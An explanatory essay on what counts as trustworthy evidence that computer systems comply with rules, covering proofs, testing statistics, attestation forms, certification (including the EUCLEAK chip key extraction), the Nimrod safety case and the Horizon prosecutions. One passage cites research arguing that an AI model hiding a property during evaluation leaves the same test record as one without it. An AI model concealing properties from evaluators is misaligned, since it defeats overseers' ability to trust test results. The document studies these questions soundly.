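# Formal and behavioural assurance for computer systems: what counts as trustworthy evidence of compliance

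## What it takes to show that a computer system complies

Computer systems count votes, work out benefit payments, choose which tax returns to audit and control car engines. Laws govern all of these jobs, so regulators, courts and buyers regularly have to decide whether a system complies. They mostly rely on a signed statement from the maker, a certificate or a passed test. Computer scientists can offer other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that a program behaves as described or a record that outsiders can check. The common aim is assurance, which means justified confidence that a system meets a stated claim. A maker's promise provides little assurance on its own, even if it is sincere and turns out to be true.

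A policymaker asks whether a system obeys a rule, but an engineer can answer only whether it meets a given specification, a precise statement of what the software itself must do, under given assumptions. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that programmers typically count any departure from the specification as a bug and anything that follows it as a feature. Legislators, however, often write vague rules on purpose. A vague clause can win a majority where a detailed one would lose it, and it leaves room for unforeseen cases. Sometimes the drafters know the problem but not the remedy, and want others to experiment. Courts then settle the meaning one dispute at a time.

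A program has to do something definite in every case from its first day, so where the law leaves a gap, the programmer fills it. Kroll and colleagues see this as a reason for lawmakers to be more specific than usual about automated decisions, because the programmer's choice applies to everyone for as long as the software is in use, and the programmer seldom knows the policy field or answers to voters.

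In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) distinguishes whether a system is "correct" in following the rules its makers laid down from whether those rules are themselves correct. Engineers have good methods for checking that a system follows its rules, but whether the rules are right is a matter for politics and law. Some legal standards, such as "informed" consent or "fair" use of a copyrighted work, cannot be defined in advance.

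### The benefit-cap program

To see how these terms differ, suppose a benefits office runs a program with two inputs, the amount a household claims and the legal cap on such payments. Both are whole numbers of cents stored in 32 bits. The program pays the smaller of the two.

The legislature's requirement is that no household receives more than the cap. The specification covers only the program. Under it, for every claim and every cap, the amount the program reports must not exceed either input and must equal one of them. To get from the specification to the requirement, the office must assume that the clerk has entered this year's cap, that the bank transfers the amount the program reports, and that each household files one claim a month. If a household splits its rent across two claims in a month, the program can meet its specification both times and the office can still break the law,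 because two payments that are each within the cap can add up to well over it.

The software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out this division between requirements, specifications and knowledge of the surroundings in the 1990s. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) builds on Jackson's work and divides the case for any system into two arguments. The first is that the code meets the specification, and a computer can in principle check all of it. The second is that a system meeting the specification will satisfy the requirement. This depends on facts about drivers, patients or clerks, which people who know the field have to confirm.

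The study's example of a failure in the second argument is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy wind in September 1993. Its software blocked reverse thrust, which helps to slow the aircraft, unless the landing gear on both sides was under compression. The designers had taken an uncompressed gear to mean that the aircraft was still in the air. On the wet runway the aircraft skimmed over the water for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, overran and hit an embankment, killing a pilot and seriously injuring dozens of people. The software had met its specification flawlessly. (The official investigation, it should be said, noted the software's deficiencies but blamed the crew for not abandoning the landing.)

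Assumptions can also stop being true when software is reused in a new system. Guidance software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket was carried over to its successor, Ariane 5, which flew differently. Kroll recounts that 37 seconds after Ariane 5's first launch, in 1996, a routine that had no purpose after lift-off tried to store a number too large for 16 bits. The main and backup computers were both running the routine, and both crashed. Direct losses came to about $370 million.

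Evidence about a program depends on more than the program itself. Suppose the maker of the benefit-cap program hands over a report of a thousand successful tests. The report is useful only if the testers knew the right answers and recorded the results honestly, their computer worked, and the office has installed the version they tested. The trusted base of a piece of evidence is everything that must be right for it to hold, including tools, hardware, people and assumptions. A proof has a different trusted base, which includes the software that checked the proof and the specification, which somebody had to write. Makers of critical systems sometimes set all this out in an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim to its evidence. The National Research Council suggests, as a rule of thumb, that reviewing such a case should cost at most a tenth as much as constructing it, so that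 independent parties can afford to do it.

### What a few tests leave open

The benefit-cap program has two inputs, each with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible values, which makes 2^64 combinations, or about 18 billion billion. A machine that tried a billion combinations every second would need about 585 years to test them all. Most real systems are even harder to test exhaustively, because they have far more than two inputs and often also depend on stored records, the time of day or other software.

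A girder that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, and the National Research Council notes that this continuity lets engineers draw wide conclusions about physical things from a few samples. Software has no such continuity. One line of code can make the benefit-cap program ignore the cap when the claim is exactly 1,234,567 cents and work correctly otherwise. A million tests on randomly chosen claims would have less than one chance in 4,000 of including that amount. Programmers do hide such code. Kroll and colleagues mention a contest for writing innocent-looking code that misbehaves when triggered, and unauthorised code that went unnoticed for years in Juniper's network security devices.

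A formal proof is a mathematical argument, checked by computer, that every possible run of a program meets its specification. If the benefit-cap program contained the rogue line, no such proof could exist. A proof is therefore very different evidence from a few tests, even when both are reported as "passed".

Tests are much stronger evidence when the tester can also read the code. If the code contains only a single comparison, all claims below the cap take one path and all claims above it take another, so the tester can learn a great deal from one test of each path and one of a claim equal to the cap. Kroll and colleagues recommend combining testing with reading the code, which requires that the code the tester reads match the running program.

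Alan Turing's work on the halting problem and a later theorem by H.G. Rice show that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Neither result rules out a proof about one particular program, and a proof is easy for the benefit-cap program. Kroll and colleagues conclude that observers can "never be certain" of a property unless the designers built the system to guarantee it. That goes too far for a program this small, but it seems right as practical advice for large ones.

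An absence claim is a claim that a system lacks some property or will never do something, such as "the program never pays more than the cap." A single counterexample refutes an absence claim, but test results can prove it only if they cover every case. Testing is even less conclusive when a system can behave differently under test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that an AI model that hides a property during evaluation produces the same evaluation record as a model that never had it. They accept behavioural evidence, meaning evidence from observing a system run, for claims about measured bias or the presence of an ability, but not for the claim that a model has no hidden objective.

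### Checks before use, review afterwards

Kroll and colleagues distinguish two ways of holding a system to its rules. Computer scientists mostly study checks before deployment, such as testing and proof. Law relies mostly on review after decisions, when a court or auditor looks at what happened to a particular person.

Reviewing a system after it goes into use is too late to prevent some harms. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, went into use based on its manufacturer's claims, and a subtle software fault let it give unsafe doses of radiation. Six accidents and three deaths followed. Advance checks, however, cannot settle questions that the law has not yet answered. If a court rules, two years after the benefit-cap program goes live, that certain households were always exempt from the cap, the proof is still valid but does not address whether those households were exempt.

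Kroll and colleagues propose using the tools of advance checking to make later review work. Ordinary log files would give the court little evidence, because a program logs only what its writers thought to log, and people with access to the files can rewrite them. The office could instead build the system to store the claim, the cap and the program version for every payment, in a form that nobody can alter undetected, and verify before launch that it always does so. Officials could then recompute what each exempt household should have received. Kroll and colleagues argue that there is no oversight if the body under review can fake its compliance. Good records also help little if nobody reads or acts on them.

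The proposal's weak point is that designers have to guess which facts a future reviewer will need. A perfect record of claims and caps does not help a court that wants to know how many children lived in the household. Kroll and colleagues concede something close to this when they warn that an oversight body cannot count on certifying a characteristic that the system's design did not provide for.

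### Why publishing the source code does not settle the matter

Requiring the maker to publish the source code, the human-readable text of the program, can help a good deal, and many people propose this simpler remedy first. But Kroll and colleagues hold that disclosure is neither sufficient to show that a process is fair nor always necessary.

Reading a system's source code may not show whether it complies. Heartbleed, a common type of programming error that put most internet users at risk, passed an open review and stayed for two years in code that anyone could read. The best commercial tools for finding that class of error also missed it. If a system uses machine learning, the code contains only the learning method, and the rule that decides people's cases comes from the data. Even a reader who understands every line cannot tell whether an office used that program in a given case. This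 is a particular problem for lotteries, because an operator can run a fair program thousands of times and announce the result it likes.

Publication also has drawbacks. Tax evaders who know which signs trigger an audit will avoid them, and the inputs to a decision may include someone's medical or financial records. In such cases an agency may be able to avoid publication. Kroll and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agency keep its rule secret and still prove that it applied the same rule to everyone, which is part of a property they call procedural regularity.

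France has tried disclosure on a program similar to the benefit-cap program, because French law requires agencies to publish the code behind such decisions. *Accountable Software Systems* (Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues), the record of an October 2023 seminar, includes a talk by Denis Merigoux of the research institute INRIA on how the national family-benefits agency, Cnaf, calculates housing benefit. The code dates from 1995, is written in COBOL, an old programming language, and is, in Merigoux's word, unreadable. The agency's public summary condenses 300 pages into two and omits edge cases that together cover the whole population. Merigoux's team found that front-line social workers trusted the algorithm completely, while more senior staff understood its principles but could not link what it did to the law behind it. The team recommended tying each step of a calculation to the legal text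 it carries out, so that outsiders can contest the result.

A second Cnaf system shows both the value and the limits of disclosure. Since January 2026 the agency has used a new statistical model to flag files at risk of overpayments above €600 over six months. According to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the published code lists the variables, their weights and how they combine into a score. The model is easy to inspect because it uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and the larger of its two versions has only 17 variables. Anyone can confirm that nationality, gender and address are not among them. But a reader needs data about people, as well as the code, to find out whether the variables that remain, such as income relative to the minimum wage, lead the agency to check some groups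 more than others.

The campaigners who took an earlier model to France's highest administrative court in October 2024 have not dropped the case. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net welcomes the release but maintains that the scoring discriminates against the poorest, and reports that France's ombudsperson agrees. In a court filing (La Quadrature du Net, 2026), the association adds that the agency was still defending the secrecy of the disputed version five days after publishing the new model. Publishing one version does not establish anything about another, just as a proof about one version of the benefit-cap program would not apply to an edited one.

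### Which claim, which assumptions, and who can check

For any piece of evidence, it is useful to ask which claim it supports, what assumptions it depends on, and who can check it without trusting the maker. A signed statement that the benefit-cap program is lawful is, strictly, evidence only that somebody signed it. A thousand passed tests show that the program behaves as expected on those thousand pairs of numbers, assuming the office runs the version that was tested, and anyone with a copy can repeat them. A proof covers all 2^64 pairs, and anyone with the program, the proof and a proof checker can confirm it, but it does not resolve the problem of the household with two claims.

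The 2007 study puts the burden of producing evidence on the developer. According to the National Academies' summary, the committee considers software "guilty until proven innocent" and expects the developer to convince the certifier or regulator.

That still leaves open who else needs convincing. The maker of the benefit-cap program has the code and the test machine, and mainly wants to find mistakes before anyone else does. A regulator can demand to see the code in confidence, but the office may be running something different. Kroll and colleagues give their highest rating to evidence that convinces the public and can be published without harm. Such evidence is probably the hardest to produce. A family whose payment was lower than expected cannot read the code and may have no reason to trust the regulator. It needs a way to check that the office applied the announced cap to the family's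 claim, without making its finances public.

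## Signed statements, certificates and legal presumptions

A family that cannot check what it is paid in benefits depends on whatever evidence the benefits office obtained when it bought the program that calculates the payment. Usually that evidence is a document, such as the maker's signed statement or a laboratory's certificate. If the office obtained none and a dispute reaches court, the judge may presume that the computer worked correctly. Such documents and presumptions settle far more disputes than formal proofs do, largely because they are cheap.

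### The American attestation form

In September 2019 intruders got into the systems of SolarWinds, a Texas maker of network-management software, and they later hid their own code in its updates. SolarWinds signed the updates as genuine and, from spring 2020, sent them to thousands of customers, including US government departments. In May 2021 President Biden issued an executive order on software security. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, told agencies to use outside software only if its maker had attested to secure development practices. According to lawyers at Covington on their blog Inside Government Contracts, OMB's definition of software includes firmware, operating systems and cloud services.

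OMB and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a common attestation form in March 2024. Under CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company signs the form. The signatory attests, "to the best of my knowledge", that the company currently and consistently uses four groups of practices. It keeps the computers it builds software on separate, monitored and behind multi-factor authentication. It makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy. It records where code came from as far as feasible. It also runs automated checks for vulnerabilities, has a policy for handling them before release, and accepts reports of flaws from outsiders.

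The software maker attached no evidence. CISA estimated that the paperwork would take three hours and 20 minutes, and warned that a wilfully false answer could be a crime. A maker that could not sign could list the practices it lacked and submit a plan for adopting them, but the agency using its software then had to ask OMB for an extension or waiver. A maker could also send an approved assessor's report instead of signing.

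Everything on the form concerns the company's habits, and nothing on it concerns what a particular program does. The maker of the benefit-cap program could sign truthfully even if the program contained the rogue line that ignores the cap when the claim is 1,234,567 cents. A well-protected build system would show, at best, that one of the maker's own programmers had put the line there. The signature also carried over to future versions of a named product until the maker gave notice that its practices had changed, so an executive could be vouching for code that nobody had written yet. (Computer scientists also use "attestation" for a chip's signed report of the software it has loaded, which is a different kind of evidence.)

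Russell Vought, OMB's director, ended the mandate on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Vought (2026) wrote that the earlier policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He added that it had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. The two-page memorandum contains no figures on the burden.

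SAFECode, a software industry group that promotes secure development, disagreed about the burden. It believed that any company with a mature security programme would already meet the requirements and have the records to show it. It also valued having a single baseline, because a vendor could attest once for the whole government and an agency short of software experts did not have to invent its own requirements. SAFECode's main complaint had been that the form covered only part of the underlying framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

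SAFECode is more persuasive on cost, at least for large vendors, but Vought's criticism that the approach was "unproven" is harder to answer. The form gave agencies no way to tell whether companies that signed it shipped safer software than companies that did not, and a careless company could sign as quickly as a careful one if it was willing to take the legal risk. That risk was real but limited, because a prosecutor would have to show that the signatory knew the statement was false. Such a signature deters lying best where someone can already check the truth another way.

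Agencies can still ask for the form. They can also require vendors by contract to supply a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the components in a product. An inventory at least describes the product. When researchers announce a flaw in a widely used component, an office that holds inventories can look up which of its programs contain it.

### Self-assessment under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

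While OMB was dropping its mandate, the European Union was phasing in a much wider one, the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act, adopted in October 2024, applies to most hardware and software on the EU market that connects to a device or network. Unlike the American form, it sets requirements for the product itself. A product must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it reaches the market, and its maker must deal with vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years.

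The European Commission has estimated that makers assess about 90 per cent of products themselves, and the EU's AI Act allows this for many high-risk AI systems. The maker analyses the risks, compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, and no outsider has to check it.

Stricter rules apply to products that the Act lists as important or critical. Makers of browsers, password managers and operating systems may assess themselves only if they follow recognised European standards or hold a suitable certificate. Firewalls need an outside assessor even if their makers follow the standards. Smartcards and other secure chips are on the short critical list, for which the Commission can make certification compulsory. As an exception, makers of free and open-source products on the important list may assess themselves if they publish the technical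 documentation, so that anyone can check it for mistakes.

The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties start in stages. The rules for appointing outside assessors apply from 11 June 2026. From 11 September 2026, makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The product requirements and the declarations do not apply until 11 December 2027.

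An official who doubts a European declaration will be able to demand the technical documentation behind it. The maker of a product that falls short can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The American form carried criminal penalties but had no such documentation behind it. The word "known" weakens the European text, since a maker that never looks for vulnerabilities will know of very few. The Act tries to close that gap by requiring regular security tests. Whether this works will depend on how many files the authorities examine, and no figures will be available before 2028.

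### What a laboratory certifies

An accredited laboratory has less reason than a product's maker to overlook a fault. The Common Criteria is the best-known scheme for certifying security products. Governments in Europe and North America developed it in the 1990s, and it has since become an international standard.

The maker of a product starts an evaluation by writing a document called the security target. It defines which parts of the product are under evaluation, which threats they should resist, what security functions they perform and what the maker assumes about their surroundings. For common product types, the maker can follow a template called a protection profile. The maker then pays a laboratory, which studies the design documents, repeats some of the maker's tests, runs others of its own and tries to break the product. At the higher levels, it also reads the source code. A public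 certification body, such as the BSI in Germany or ANSSI in France, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which other countries may recognise by agreement.

The evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, measure how thoroughly a laboratory evaluated a product, not how much protection the product provides. In 2002 Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000, a high level for an operating system. The evaluation used a protection profile meant for a well-managed, non-hostile community of users, which required protection against casual or inadvertent attempts to breach security. Microsoft met those requirements, but a buyer who connected the system to the internet also needed protection against deliberate, hostile attacks.

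Secure chips are a better test of the scheme, because the claim made for them is close to what buyers want. These small processors sit in bank cards, passports and login keys, and are supposed to protect their secrets even when a thief has the device in a laboratory. Evaluators grade resistance to attack on a separate scale, and many of these chips reach its top grade.

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, described how to extract the secret key from chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers, including those in the YubiKey 5, a widely used login key. The chips sign messages with a standard method, ECDSA. To sign a message with fingerprint h, the chip picks a fresh random number k, computes a number r from it, and then computes

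s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N

where d is the secret key and N is a public constant. The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the secret key, because d = r⁻¹(k·s − h) mod N and everything else on the right is known. The chip therefore has to protect k as carefully as d.

Infineon's software computed k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a chain of divisions whose timing depends on the numbers involved. To hide k, the programmers first multiplied it by a random number, but that number was too short. Roche held a probe near the chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions, reconstructed the product from the timing and searched for the random number. An attacker would need the device for a few minutes and equipment costing about €10,000. The computation afterwards took Roche about a day.

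Roche estimates that the flaw had been in Infineon's chips for more than 14 years. In that time, the chips and the faulty library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest grades of attack resistance, and just under 30 smaller reviews to maintain certificates.

If each of those 80 evaluations had had an independent one-in-twenty chance of catching the flaw, the probability of all 80 missing it would have been below 2 per cent. The chance may have been smaller, but more plausibly the evaluations were far from independent. Many covered the same code. The chip version in the YubiKey received five certificates between 2014 and 2022, all with the same version of the signature library. The evaluators probably also shared a blind spot with everyone else in the field, since Roche quotes an earlier academic paper that treated this algorithm as safe from such measurements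 because no attack had been published. A top certificate shows that skilled people tried and failed to break the product with the attacks they knew in the time they had.

Certification still has some value. Roche, a specialist, needed two years of intermittent work to find the flaw, and he advises people to go on using the affected keys, which protect well against the far more common danger of fake login pages. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already moving to its own signature software and switched in May 2024. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some BSI-certified products needed a new certificate, which they could get only by updating their software.

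When Infineon had a repair ready, it offered Roche a corrected chip to examine. Roche declined because it would be hard to confirm without the source code that the repair was what Infineon described. Roche left the checking to the evaluation laboratories, which can read the code. A buyer can read only the public summary of an evaluation because the laboratory's full report stays confidential.

### Assurance cases and the Nimrod

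The National Research Council's 2007 study, whose division of the case into two arguments underlies the previous section, asked for three things from anyone who calls a system dependable. The first was explicit claims. No system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so the maker should state which properties matter, in what surroundings and with how much confidence. The second was evidence that the system has those properties, in the form of an assurance case (the study's term is "dependability case"). Following a good process would not be enough. The third was expertise. The study's committee declined to prescribe particular methods, but expected makers who depart from best practice to know what they are doing and to be able to justify it.

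It also held that nobody should regard software as dependable if the maker disclaims any warranty or other remedy when its claims about the software turn out to be false. Most commercial software came with such a disclaimer, and still does.

An assurance case for the benefit-cap program would start from the claim that no household receives more than the cap. It would then list the narrower claims that together imply this one, each with its evidence. A proof might support the claim that the program never reports more than the cap it was given, and a second clerk's initials might support the claim that the first clerk typed in the right cap. The writer would also have to show that each household files only one claim a month, and would probably find no evidence for that. The main benefit of writing an assurance case is finding such gaps, which requires a writer who wants to find them.

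The best-documented failure of an assurance case involved an aircraft, and the reasons for the failure had little to do with the technology. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft flown since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably leaked into a bay beside the bomb compartment and met a very hot air duct. The duct and the refuelling equipment were modifications that had posed a fire risk for decades.

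The aircraft had a safety case, the usual British name for an assurance case about safety. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, compiled it between 2001 and 2005 with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod, and with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The engineers listed the danger of fire in the relevant part of the aircraft but graded it improbable. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the listed hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", and had not disclosed this at the meeting where it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ supported the result without having read the company's reports. Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

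Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for more than 30 years. People who assume this treat the safety case as paperwork that confirms what they already know. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later objected more generally that engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She thought they would learn more if they had to show how it could be unsafe.

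Supporters of assurance cases have taken this seriously. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the cases but rename them "risk cases", make them short and readable, and have the people who operate the equipment write them. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed that authors record every doubt they can think of, and show how they resolved it or why they accept it. These changes are sensible, though a bored author can list doubts as carelessly as anything else. The Nimrod documents contained the clues, and a reviewer who read them could have asked why so many hazards were still unresolved. This seems to support the committee's wish to make reviews easy, but a review prevents nothing if the reviewer does not read the case.

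### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999 the British Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system for which Fujitsu later became responsible, in its branches. Most branches are small businesses whose owners, the subpostmasters, work under contract. Horizon kept a running total of the cash and stock that each branch should hold. If a count came up short, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference, and in many cases it prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting. It could bring these cases itself, without the police or the public prosecutor.

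Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen appeared to stick, and each further press of the button recorded the transfer again, until Horizon showed £32,000 and the branch seemed to be £24,000 short.

According to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the system. Lower figures of about 700 generally count only cases the Post Office brought itself. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000.

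The law on computer evidence changed just as Horizon arrived. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer's records had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission for England and Wales recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the section. As Mason recounts in *Evidence from computers*, the commission thought the section served "no useful purpose" and did not expect repeal to burden defendants too heavily. It accepted an expert's view that most computer errors are immediately obvious or come from bad data. The Post Office had supported repeal because it worried that prosecutions might fail on technical requirements. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

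In Mason's view this reversed the burden of proof in practice, because defendants now had to show why a court should not rely on the computer's output. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence defendants needed, including a log of known errors that most subpostmasters had never heard of. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010, and her defence sought more of the system's records than the Post Office supplied. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with those of 38 others.

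The presumption also rests on a statistical mistake when a prosecutor uses the computer's output to select cases. Suppose Horizon had invented a shortfall only once in every 10,000 monthly accounts. With 12,000 branches, that would make about 14 false shortfalls a year, and a witness could truthfully have testified that the system was right 99.99 per cent of the time. But the Post Office chose its cases from branches with shortfalls, so the court needed to know how those 14 compared with the number of subpostmasters who had really stolen that year, and nobody had that figure.

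A court first fully examined Horizon's reliability in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil claim by 555 subpostmasters. In December 2019, when the system had been producing evidence for two decades, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He found that the next version was only somewhat better, and that bugs in both had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. In 2024 the government introduced legislation that overturned around 900 convictions, as Computer Weekly reports in *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*. Lloyd reports that compensation paid to 14,000 people had passed £1.7 billion by the end of September 2026.

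An older case suggests that section 69 might not have saved them. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* describes the case of Narinder Aujla, a subpostmaster in Dudley who began to see unexplained losses about a year after getting the program. He covered the small ones with his own money. When they grew, the Post Office's helpline advised him to carry them over to the next week, and the total kept rising. In March 1998 a Crown Court jury convicted him of theft over a £10,000 loss, and he served time in prison. Investigators for the government have since found a reasonable likelihood that Capture could create shortfalls.

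Section 69 was still in force at Aujla's trial. A prosecutor could satisfy it with a certificate from someone responsible for the computer, who had only to state that it was working properly to the best of his or her knowledge and belief. The House of Lords had ruled in 1993 that a store detective could vouch for a shop's tills. Section 69 rightly put the burden on the prosecution, but in routine cases it required little more than the American form later did.

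Reform has moved slowly. The government opened a call for evidence in January 2025. The Ministry of Justice's announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, blamed the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose, and said that no rule about computers can stop a party from misleading a court. It also warned that trials would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, because fraud cases can involve thousands of digital documents and many sexual offence cases depend on phone messages. But it accepted that changing the presumption could help defendants question the evidence against them.

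On 10 March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Under the amendment, courts could still admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). They would have to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. This largely meets the ministry's worry about volume, since most text messages would go through unchallenged, although defendants might raise challenges merely to cause delay. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, cited a letter from the minister on practice abroad. In France a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output. He pointed out that trials in those countries have not ground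 to a halt.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, trusting the minister to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. In the same debate, as Parallel Parliament records, Baroness Kidron asked how people accused because of a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced it.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee then approved modest draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. According to its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026), the aim was to encourage compliance with conditions that statute already imposes on hearsay evidence, so the draft would leave the presumption in place. The committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules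 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the part on hearsay. Meanwhile, the Post Office is contesting the first appeals over Capture, including one on behalf of the late Patricia Owen, whose solicitors commissioned a report in 1997 that identified faults in the program.

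## Tests of behaviour, and the diesel cars that recognised the test

A buyer or regulator can run a computer system and watch what it does instead of presuming that it works. The tester does not need to understand the code or trust the people who wrote it. If each test either passes or fails, statisticians can also calculate how strong the evidence from a run of passes is, which nobody can do for a signature.

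### What a run of successes is worth

Suppose a tester runs the benefit-cap program on n claims, drawn at random from the kind that households really file, and the program pays the right amount every time. Call the unknown probability that it gets such a claim wrong p. The program then passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how large p could be before this clean result becomes a surprise, and by convention treats anything less likely than 5 per cent as a surprise. The limit is where

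(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n independent, representative trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A thousand passed tests therefore put the program's error rate below about three claims in a thousand. An office that pays a million claims a month would want a lower limit, because this one allows up to about 3,000 wrong payments a month. A million passed tests would reduce that to about three.

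Engineers of critical systems aim for much lower failure rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement as the one for civil airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion (10⁹) hours of operation. A limit this strict is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. But demonstrating it by the rule of three would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is some 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

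Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a similar result by a different route in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Ten copies would cut the wait to 114,000 years and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but such computers are expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought test budgets would rarely allow more than ten. A firm estimate needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

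Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should expect after watching a system run. If the observer starts with no knowledge of its reliability and it then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will survive a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is one half. For even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, it must first run for a billion. An observer who already has good grounds for confidence needs less testing, but then the testing adds little. In one example, an engineer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

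### Attempts to shorten the test

Developers usually run a program until it fails, fix the fault and carry on. If the gaps between failures lengthen, the program is improving, and reliability growth models extrapolate from those gaps. Butler and Finelli fitted one to an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target for a ten-hour flight, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running (by coincidence, the same figure as before).

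Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini show this with failure data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Other researchers found that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious assessor cannot simply rely on the confidence gained before the fix.

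Hardware makers build reliable machines from less reliable parts by installing several of the same part and using the majority result. Some software engineers have tried the same with programs written by separate teams. If two programs each failed on one input in 10,000, and their failures were independent, they would fail together on only one in 100 million. In experiments, though, separately written programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input on which the first program fails is probably a difficult one, so the second program is more likely than average to fail on it too. Measuring how often the two fail together means testing them together, which again requires billions of hours of testing.

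A company might instead point to its record as evidence. If its development method has worked on all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about the method, the probability that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

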